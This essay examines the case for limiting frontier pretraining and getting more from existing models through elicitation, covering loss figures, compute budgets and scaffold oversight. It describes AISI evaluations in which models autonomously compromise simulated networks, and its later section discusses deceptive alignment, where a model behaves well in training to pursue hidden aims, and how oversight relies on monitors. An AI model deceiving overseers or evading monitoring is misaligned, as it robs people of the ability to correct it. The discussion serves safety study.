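# Using existing AI models better instead of training larger ones: the case for a coordinated limit on frontier training

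## What is being proposed, and how AI models are built

A company that wants a more capable AI system can train a larger model or get more out of one it already has. It can give the existing model tools, let it reason for longer, let it try a task several times, or train it further on particular kinds of work. Most developers do all of this and train larger models too. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that developers should rely on the models they have and hold off on the next large training runs. They think a weaker model working in steps people can follow may be safer than a stronger one that reaches the same results on its own.

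The proposal concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published figures on how the company's training had improved over the years and suggested shared limits. Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, which makes Claude, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. Understanding that exchange, or the older argument behind it, requires some knowledge of how these companies build a model.

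### How developers make a frontier model

Work on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, begins with pretraining. Software cuts a very large body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The developer runs these tokens through a network whose parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program changes the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant because it may well answer a question with more questions.

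A base model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning because they all help with prediction. No one writes these particular abilities into it. Pachocki stresses that it was far from clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of predictive skill. This is the main reason proposals for restraint focus on pretraining.

Developers then train the base model further. They show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers have also used it to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could already make good use of written reasoning,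 and Pachocki says this prompted OpenAI to train models to reason this way.

A trained model only takes in text or images and puts out text. To do a job over many steps, it needs a scaffold (some writers say "harness"), ordinary software that passes it instructions, runs the code it writes, fetches web pages and feeds back the results. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats any test score as the joint result of the model, its settings, the scaffold and the scoring method, and changing any one of them can change the score considerably. The last stage is running the trained model, which is called inference, and every extra minute of reasoning or repeated attempt requires more of it.

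Pachocki calls the work that follows pretraining "elicitation", since on this view the base model already has the abilities and later work only draws them out, while Kaplan says reinforcement learning "teaches". If later training only draws out existing abilities, the base model sets some limit on what anyone can get from it. But if later training adds new abilities, a developer could stop pretraining larger models and still make stronger ones.

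### Where the money and computation go

AI developers appear to spend only a minority of their research and development computing budgets on the final training runs that produce their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs took 9.6 percent of what OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, machine-written training data and models that the companies never released. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

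Their figure for a final run covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and developers rarely disclose the split. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on tasks, which leaves more of the chips' capacity idle than pretraining does, so a dollar spent on it buys fewer arithmetic operations.

Serving customers takes another large share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its computation in 2025 for research and development and half for inference. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the company's stock-market filing that serving customers took at most 27 percent of an $8.95 billion bill for the first half of 2026, and that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's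 own use of Claude.

A rule against the next large pretraining run would therefore leave most of a developer's research budget available for elicitation. The developer would also still have the chips needed to break the rule. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4.

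### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Developers judge a base model by how well it predicts text that they kept out of its training. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. If the test text has *n* tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity = e^loss, where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718.

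Suppose the text reads "She filled the kettle with water", and count each word as one token. After "She filled the", the model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.125, then "with" 0.25 and "water" 0.5. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2.079, 1.386 and 0.693. Their average, the loss, is 1.386, and e raised to that power, the perplexity, is 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might have given the same three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, for a loss of 1.012 and a perplexity of about 2.75.

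The published loss values are close together. On OpenAI's main test set, which is the company's own code, Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the later model. A change in the second decimal place of the loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do. The loss can never reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much.

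A loss figure means little unless we know how it was measured, because it depends on the test text and on how the software splits that text into tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Microsoft could place its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's scale, at 0.819, only because it had OpenAI's test set and used the same tokens. The figure also describes only the base model. Reinforcement learning, a longer chain of thought or a better scaffold can greatly improve a system's performance without changing its pretraining loss.

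### What counts as a smaller model

In this debate, a "smaller" model is best understood as one with weaker pretraining, meaning a higher loss on the same test. The number of parameters, which people often use instead, is a poor guide. The online notes *scaling laws* summarise the standard counterexample, the Chinchilla experiment of 2022. A model with 70 billion parameters clearly beat one with 280 billion, using about the same computation but training on roughly five times as much text.

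Training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a better guide, but the same amount achieves more each year as methods improve. In early 2025 Anthropic said that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025). According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 also stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

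Defining size by loss has odd results too. Faisal also includes Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which lists their loss alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
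| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are the same size by the definition used here, and the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from work done after pretraining. GPT-4.5 is larger than o3 but scores lower. A smaller model can therefore be more capable than a larger one, and the whole proposal relies on this.

### The proposal and its versions

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, was the first to state the idea clearly, in 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out. Hobbyists were using programs such as AutoGPT to make the model break a goal into steps and carry them out, mostly without much success. Christiano raised the idea while arguing that evaluators should publish what such agents can and cannot do, even if this helped people build better ones. If existing models could already be transformative with the right agent design,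 he wrote, the most important thing by far would be "noticing this overhang and slowing down progress past GPT-4", and getting the transformative work out of relatively safe models instead of overshooting.

Christiano's claim was conditional. He did not say that GPT-4 was such a model, and he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety. His reasons for favouring agents over larger models were that people can check the steps an agent takes and that neglected potential tends to get used all at once later. In the discussion that followed, he granted that it would be safest not to build powerful AI for a very long time, but he thought this would require too much coordination between countries. He presented smaller models under closer supervision as something easier to ask of them.

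Developers continued past GPT-4, but OpenAI's base models barely improved for a long while. Mowshowitz reads the published curve as showing that GPT-5.2 had only slightly stronger pretraining than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. On that reading, almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. A change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens may distort the comparison somewhat. OpenAI thus spent years getting more out of a roughly constant base model, with no agreement to do so. This differs somewhat from what Christiano described, because he had in mind scaffolds that people design and can read, whereas much of OpenAI's gain came from reinforcement learning.

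People who want developers to limit frontier training may mean any of three arrangements. The strictest is a lasting ceiling, under which no one pretrains a model beyond a set level, with no date or event set for lifting the rule. Christiano said that "no big models" would be much easier to enforce than a ban on reinforcement learning. Under a ceiling, the public gets only what developers can draw out of the permitted models, so the case for one depends on how much that is.

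A delay is less restrictive than a permanent ceiling. Developers stop at a given level until they meet a stated safety milestone, which is the form Pachocki favours. In the meantime, people have to rely on existing models, which could do some of the safety research needed to meet the milestone. The wording of the milestone matters a lot, because the delay becomes a permanent ceiling if nobody can meet the milestone, and hardly restrains anybody if the milestone is vague.

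The third arrangement is a speed limit. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the world could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Their wording covers capability from any source, so a much better scaffold would count toward the limit just as a larger model would. A speed limit on pretraining alone would instead shift effort into elicitation.

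Real measures can mix these forms. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable successors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), which is scornful of the effort, adds that the company wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The six-week delay is loosely tied to a purpose, while a fixed wait after each model works as a speed limit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) does not count withholding a finished model from the public as pacing, because the developer's capabilities keep growing in private.

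### What the proposal needs

The proposal first requires that elicitation make existing models useful enough. Christiano's test was whether AI could help with alignment research or help bring about a response from governments, and a model can pass it while falling well short of everything its owners might want. If existing models can't be improved enough to pass, delaying larger ones gains time but little else, and the pressure to train them will grow.

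The elicited system must also be safer than a larger model *at equal performance*. Comparing today's model with next year's stronger one doesn't test this, because a weaker system is nearly always less dangerous. The fair comparison is between a smaller model with extensive elicitation and a larger one with less, when both can do the same work. The result may depend on whether the elicitation uses readable scaffolds or heavy reinforcement learning.

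Chips and research ideas would keep accumulating during a limit on frontier training. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), put Anthropic's spending on computation at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a developer growing at that rate paused for a year, its first training run after the limit ended could be several times larger than the one it skipped, and such a sudden jump might be worse than the steady growth it replaced.

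Finally, enough rivals have to hold back too, or the cautious developer hands them the lead. The more a company can still get from its existing model through elicitation, the less it gives up by not training the next one, which makes holding back easier.

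## How much more an existing model can be made to do

What people give up under a limit on training depends on how much more developers can get from the models they already have. Some methods change only the model's input or what other software does with its output. Others change the model's parameters without repeating its pretraining.

### Prompts, longer reasoning and tools

Rewording a request takes almost no effort, and it has sometimes greatly improved a model's results. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that an OpenAI model solved 17.7 percent of a set of school arithmetic problems, and 78.7 percent when they added the words "Let's think step by step". A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, so if it has to answer immediately, it must do the whole sum in one pass. If it writes out intermediate results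 first, it can work from them.

Developers have since trained their models to reason this way by default, so a clever prompt now adds less. Users can still let a model reason for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in AISI's tests, performance was still rising at a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, the length of several hundred novels.

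Tools help with things that models do badly. A language model is unreliable at long multiplication, but it can write a line of code for the calculation, which the scaffold can run to return the answer. Scaffolds also store notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* projected scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The forecast was 54 percent for agents with plain scaffolds and 87 percent for agents with carefully tuned scaffolds and more inference compute. These figures are extrapolations from earlier trends, but they illustrate how much a test score can depend on the testers' effort.

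A scaffold can't make up for a model that makes too many mistakes. If a job has 32 steps that must all go right, and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.95³², or about 19 percent. At 99 percent per step, the chance is 72 percent. This probably explains much of why AutoGPT and similar programs disappointed people in 2023. GPT-4 could do most of the individual steps, but at some point it made an error and continued without correcting it.

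### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Another way to get more from a model is to have it try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (*p* = 0.05) and makes 50 attempts (*k* = 50), the chance that all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.077, so at least one succeeds about 92 percent of the time. Repeated attempts help much less when *p* is tiny, and not at all when it is zero. At one chance in a thousand, 50 attempts give a success rate of only 5 percent, and it takes 693 to reach even odds.

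In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had an open coding model attempt a set of software repairs. It fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. The best system of the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt. The bugs came with tests that a correct repair had to pass, so software could identify the successful attempts.

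Without such a check, the user has 50 answers and doesn't know which two or three are right. Picking one at random brings the success rate back to 5 percent. Taking the most common answer works if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, but a correct answer that turns up one time in twenty will usually be outvoted. Brown and colleagues found this problem in mathematics. The models they tested produced at least one correct answer for over 95 percent of problems when given 10,000 attempts, but voting and automatic scoring stopped improving after a few hundred, and many of the correct answers went unused.

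An imperfect checker limits the gain too. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a fraction *f* of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

For *p* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.1, this is about 34 percent. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so running the model more often yields more accepted answers of the same poor quality. Cutting *f* to 0.01 raises the figure to 84 percent. Once a model has some chance of success, improving the checker can therefore help more than making further attempts.

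Checks also help inside a long job. In the 32-step job with 95 percent reliability per step, a perfect checker that allows one retry whenever a step fails would raise each step's reliability to 99.75 percent and the whole job's reliability from 19 percent to about 92 percent. This is the most favourable case for using weaker models in scaffolds. It assumes that someone can tell immediately whether a step went right and that the second try doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

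Some kinds of work can be checked very reliably. A program can verify a formal proof, software has tests, and a hacker knows whether a password works. Essays, business plans and most policy advice have no comparable checks. Safety research, which existing models would help with under the proposal, is somewhere in between. Researchers can measure whether a new monitoring tool catches planted misbehaviour, but checking an argument that a method will still work on future models is much harder.

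### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The remaining methods change the model itself. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples of the desired work. The computation is fairly cheap, but the examples may be expensive. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes. The companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year.

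Reinforcement learning is similar to repeated attempts with a checker, except that the model retains the improvement. After hundreds or thousands of scored tries at each task, a model that needed 50 attempts may succeed on the first. The developer pays for the extra attempts once, during training, so users don't have to pay for them on every task.

Patel points out that reinforcement learning requires a model that already has some chance of reaching the correct solution. If that chance is 5% per attempt, 500 attempts give about 25 successes to learn from, but if it is one in a million, they will almost certainly give none. Developers can overcome this by adding expert examples, or by starting with easier tasks and moving to harder ones as the model improves.

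In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out those a model already has from pretraining. They compared open base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had many attempts. Training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and had apparently made some rarer solutions harder to find.

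*Neural Thickets* (2026) supports a similar view with experiments that randomly changed a pretrained model's parameters and tested whether the altered copies did better on particular tasks. Improvements on one task or another were common among copies whose parameters stayed close to the originals. If random changes produce specialists that easily, pretraining must have left the model only a small parameter change away from many abilities that it doesn't display.

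None of this proves that the base model closely limits what further training can achieve. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small models with short training runs. In a longer run, practice on moderately hard tasks can raise the chance of success on harder ones, so tasks the model had no realistic chance of solving at first may become learnable.

### The exchange rate between training and elicitation

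Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed "compute-equivalent gain" as a common unit for comparing these methods with larger training runs in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a scaffold has a gain of 5, a model with the scaffold performs as well as a model without it that was trained with five times the compute.

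They worked out this figure for published methods of prompting, tool use, scaffolding, choosing among answers and generating training data. Most methods had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The estimates came from other people's published results and mostly covered one benchmark each, so a gain of 20 in arithmetic isn't evidence of a similar gain in writing. Multiplying the gains of several methods could overstate their combined effect, because two methods may correct the same mistakes.

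*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), published by Epoch AI, estimates how much more compute a developer must use to run a model in order to use less to train it. When answers are easy to check, repeated attempts can cut the training compute needed by a factor of up to about 1,000, but this takes roughly a million times as much inference compute. When answers are hard to check, the reduction is at most about tenfold and takes around 30 times as much inference compute.

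Whether a millionfold increase in inference is practical depends on how often the work has to be done. Suppose a developer keeps using a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of training a new one with 10²⁶, which saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the existing model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, and needs an extra million tokens per task to match the new one, each task uses an extra 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It would take 450 million tasks to use up the saving. A safety research programme might never run that many, but a company with a billion users would do so quickly. Using this much inference therefore suits a small amount of valuable work much better than a mass product.

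### More capability at the same loss

Those 2023 estimates describe models now several generations old. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models is much more recent, though it measures gains in points on Anthropic's version of the capability index instead of multiples of compute. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of thought, so the 10-point gap between them is a fair guess at the gain from stronger pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses, so the 22-point gap between them is what reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together added.

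Anthropic's models show the same thing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's charts, lists these figures. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so their losses are not comparable.

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
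| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnets gained more than 10 points in about eight months with no change in loss. Among the 2026 models, scores rise as loss falls, but quite unevenly. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 scored 2 points higher than Opus 5.5, though the drop in loss was three times as large.

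The Sonnet figures may overstate the gains from elicitation, however. At the end of 2024 the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, which recounts the report, Anthropic used that model to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score its answers during training. If so, some of the later Sonnets' improvement came from a larger model. Under a strict ceiling on pretraining, developers would have to achieve the same gains without one.

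At OpenAI, the gains at least continued for a long time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes that has continued since that year, that the speed-up was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such speed-up in 2024, but their rate of progress similarly doubled in late 2025. The thread suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both speed-ups, reaching Anthropic a year later.

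This would mean that reinforcement learning lastingly raised the rate of progress rather than giving a one-time gain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155 that December. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly stronger than GPT-4's, so OpenAI could still get more from a base model of about that quality.

### What arrived only with stronger pretraining

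Pachocki thinks pretraining matters most because of the abilities that appeared when the loss fell. His account of OpenAI's models runs as follows.

| Pretraining loss | What became possible |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of written reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

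He expects more to emerge at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what. According to figures in 机器之心, OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had reached 0.732, which is not very far from that range.

The mathematics is his best evidence. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year and had every reason to get as much as possible out of each model. Proofs are also comparatively easy to check, so repeated attempts should have worked well. Yet results came in large numbers only when the company switched to the model at 0.76.

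A similar case in cybersecurity is better documented. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder successor to The Last Ones, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agents started without login credentials and had to take control of the network's research systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

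GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

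The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. These advantages make the result weaker evidence about real companies, but they matter less for the comparison between models, as long as GPT-5.6 Sol had them too.

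The models have similar losses. Microsoft puts GPT-5.6 Sol's base model at around 0.82, in the same range as its own, and GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. Between those two losses, models went from never completing one task to always completing it.

A jump of this kind can hide a more gradual change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. The two were fairly close on short, separate tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average success was 100 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 94 in simulated network attacks, and 100 against 85 in finding and exploiting flaws. They were practically level in evading detection. On longer scenarios GPT-6 Astra did much better, with 63 percent against 14 on the easy ones and 39 against 17 on the hard ones. This is roughly what we would expect when every task in a long job has to succeed. At 85 percent each, five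 tasks in a row all succeed only 44 percent of the time, and a real attack takes far more than five.

Better elicitation might get more out of GPT-5.6 Sol than its few failed runs suggest. AISI notes that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could all improve performance, and this must apply to GPT-5.6 Sol too. If its chance of success were one in a thousand per run, 693 runs would give it an even chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price per run, that would cost about $116,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a training run. But its chance may have been far lower, and there are too few failed runs to distinguish the two cases.

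### Whether lower loss caused the jumps

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides their loss. They have had more reinforcement learning, on better tasks, and they run in better scaffolds. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts that it establishes a cause, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz finds this unlikely, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

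The published figures allow a rough check. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 should have added about 50 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, only 27 points above o3, and some of that gain surely came from better reinforcement learning. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps as the loss approaches its floor, which would make the shortfall even harder to explain.

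Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the losses of OpenAI's released models and found a sharp bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, or seven times as fast. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

This could still be consistent with Pachocki's view. Before 2026, OpenAI's gains on the index came mostly from work after pretraining, so a sevenfold speed-up in pretraining would multiply only a small part of the total. The index may also miss the abilities he has in mind, because it combines scores from existing benchmarks. A model that begins to solve open problems in mathematics would score only slightly higher on tests that earlier models already did well on.

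A cleaner test would give the same later training to base models of different strength. Anthropic did something close to this when it put Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2, whose loss was 0.006 lower, scored 2 points higher. This suggests that a stronger base model has a real but modest effect, at least when the two models are both strong and close together. For the proposal, it would be more useful if OpenAI ran the opposite experiment and applied its newest reinforcement learning and scaffolds to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the result still failed on Zero Energy, there would be a much better case that stronger pretraining was necessary.

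Until someone does that, it seems reasonable to think stronger pretraining contributed to both jumps, because OpenAI had tried hard to get the same results in mathematics without it. No one knows how much it contributed, or whether another year of work on the older models would have achieved the same results.

### Smaller models and the flaws that Mythos found

Tests of smaller open models, whose parameters anyone can download, also show what weaker pretraining can do with help. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious and long-hidden flaws in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort (2026), of the security company AISLE, tried to reproduce some of Anthropic's showcase examples. He gave eight models the relevant piece of code from the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight spotted the flaw, including one that used only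 3.6 billion parameters for each token.

This was considerable help, because someone had already found the right place to look. A scaffold could in principle provide the same help by giving a small model every function in a large program, one at a time. But if a program has 10,000 functions, one of them has a serious flaw, and the model raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest, the real flaw will be mixed in with about 100 false alarms. Someone or something must check them all, and the most convincing check is to write a working attack.

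Mythos Preview may have been ahead mainly in writing attacks. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What I learned this week* that earlier models could find individual flaws, while Mythos could combine five into an exploit that needed all of them. He attributes its apparent leap more to this all-or-nothing property of cyberattacks than to an unusual increase in intelligence. If he is right, a scaffold that tests each step of an exploit separately might close much of the gap between a weaker model and Mythos, provided the weaker model can work out which steps to try.

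Open models are about seven months behind the leading closed ones at carrying out complete attacks, judging by AISI tests described in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In those tests, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI had not tuned the open models for the test and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 71 DeepSeek attempts cost about as much as one Opus attempt. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had a 5 percent chance of completing the attack each time, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts would be about 97 percent.

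## Why a weaker model working in visible steps may be safer

Getting a weaker model to match a stronger one is worthwhile only if the result is safer to use, and the case that it is safer rests largely on oversight. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A strong model that answers directly gives an overseer little beyond the answer, whereas a weaker model that needs many written steps to reach the same answer also leaves a record of how it got there, and the overseer can interrupt it before it finishes.

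### One task in two systems

Suppose a hospital has 12 offers for a year's supply of surgical gloves and wants an AI system to choose one. A strong model could read all 12 and recommend offer 7, with a paragraph of reasons. The purchasing manager can judge whether the reasons are sensible but can't easily tell whether they produced the choice. If the model misread the price in offer 4, the reply might not show it.

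A weaker model might do the same job in a scaffold that splits it into stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the manager can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | One call to the model drafts the requirements and their weights | The list, before the model reads any offer |
| Reading | Twelve separate calls each extract the price, delivery time and safety certificates from one offer | Each figure beside the passage it came from |
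| Scoring | Ordinary software applies the weights | The whole calculation |
| Checking | Another call compares the figures with the documents | Every mismatch it reports |
| Recommendation | A last call drafts a recommendation from the results | The draft and the figures behind it |
| Order | Software sends the order if the manager approves | The final decision |

Suppose offer 4 quotes a price per box of 200 gloves, but the model records it as the price per box of 100, so the offer looks twice as expensive as it is. The manager or the checking call can spot the error by comparing the recorded figure with the passage beside it, then correct it and rerun the scoring without repeating the rest of the work. If the model made this mistake in 4 of the 12 offers, checking 3 offers at random would turn up at least one error about 75 percent of the time.

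The structure also limits what each call can do. The call that processes offer 4 doesn't receive the other offers, so it can't determine which figures would change the result. The calls share only the text that the scaffold passes between them, and people can read all of it. When a single model writes one long chain of thought, its later steps also draw on internal calculations from earlier steps, and nobody can read those calculations directly. Christiano argued in 2023 for scaffolds with readable parts. Most later measurements concern a single model's chain of thought, so they only partly test his argument.

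### Christiano's arguments

Christiano claimed that, at a fixed level of capability, people are safer the more they rely on language-model agents and the less on larger models. He gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

An agent such as AutoGPT pursues a goal by taking steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so at every step the model estimates what people would accept. Christiano thought that even 2023 models would avoid a sub-plan that people would reject. But acceptable steps can still add up to a bad result. Each of the hospital's weights might look reasonable, yet together they might favour a supplier that can't deliver in an emergency, so someone has to review the whole plan as well as the steps.

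Hidden goals should also be less likely in a weaker model. Researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because it has worked out that this will let it pursue some other aim later. Christiano tied the risk to the complexity of the model that developers optimise end to end, rewarding the final result and letting training find the internal method. A model needs considerable ability to keep up this deception from one task to the next without writing its plan down. If a scaffold gets the same work out of a weaker model, each part has less of that ability, and human designers rather than training determine how the parts communicate. The argument is serious, but it relies more on reasoning about how training works than on counts of hidden goals in weak and strong models. It has also become harder to apply, because the models that a limit would now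 permit are far more capable than GPT-4, the model Christiano had in mind.

Splitting up a task gives overseers more points at which to check the work and intervene. The hospital's manager can change the weights, have a different model read the offers, or ask for a second opinion on one figure. With a direct answer, the manager can only accept it, reject it or ask again. These options help only if someone uses them. A company that runs thousands of such jobs a day will leave most of the reading to other AI models, so its oversight will depend as much on how good those monitors are as on how good the record is.

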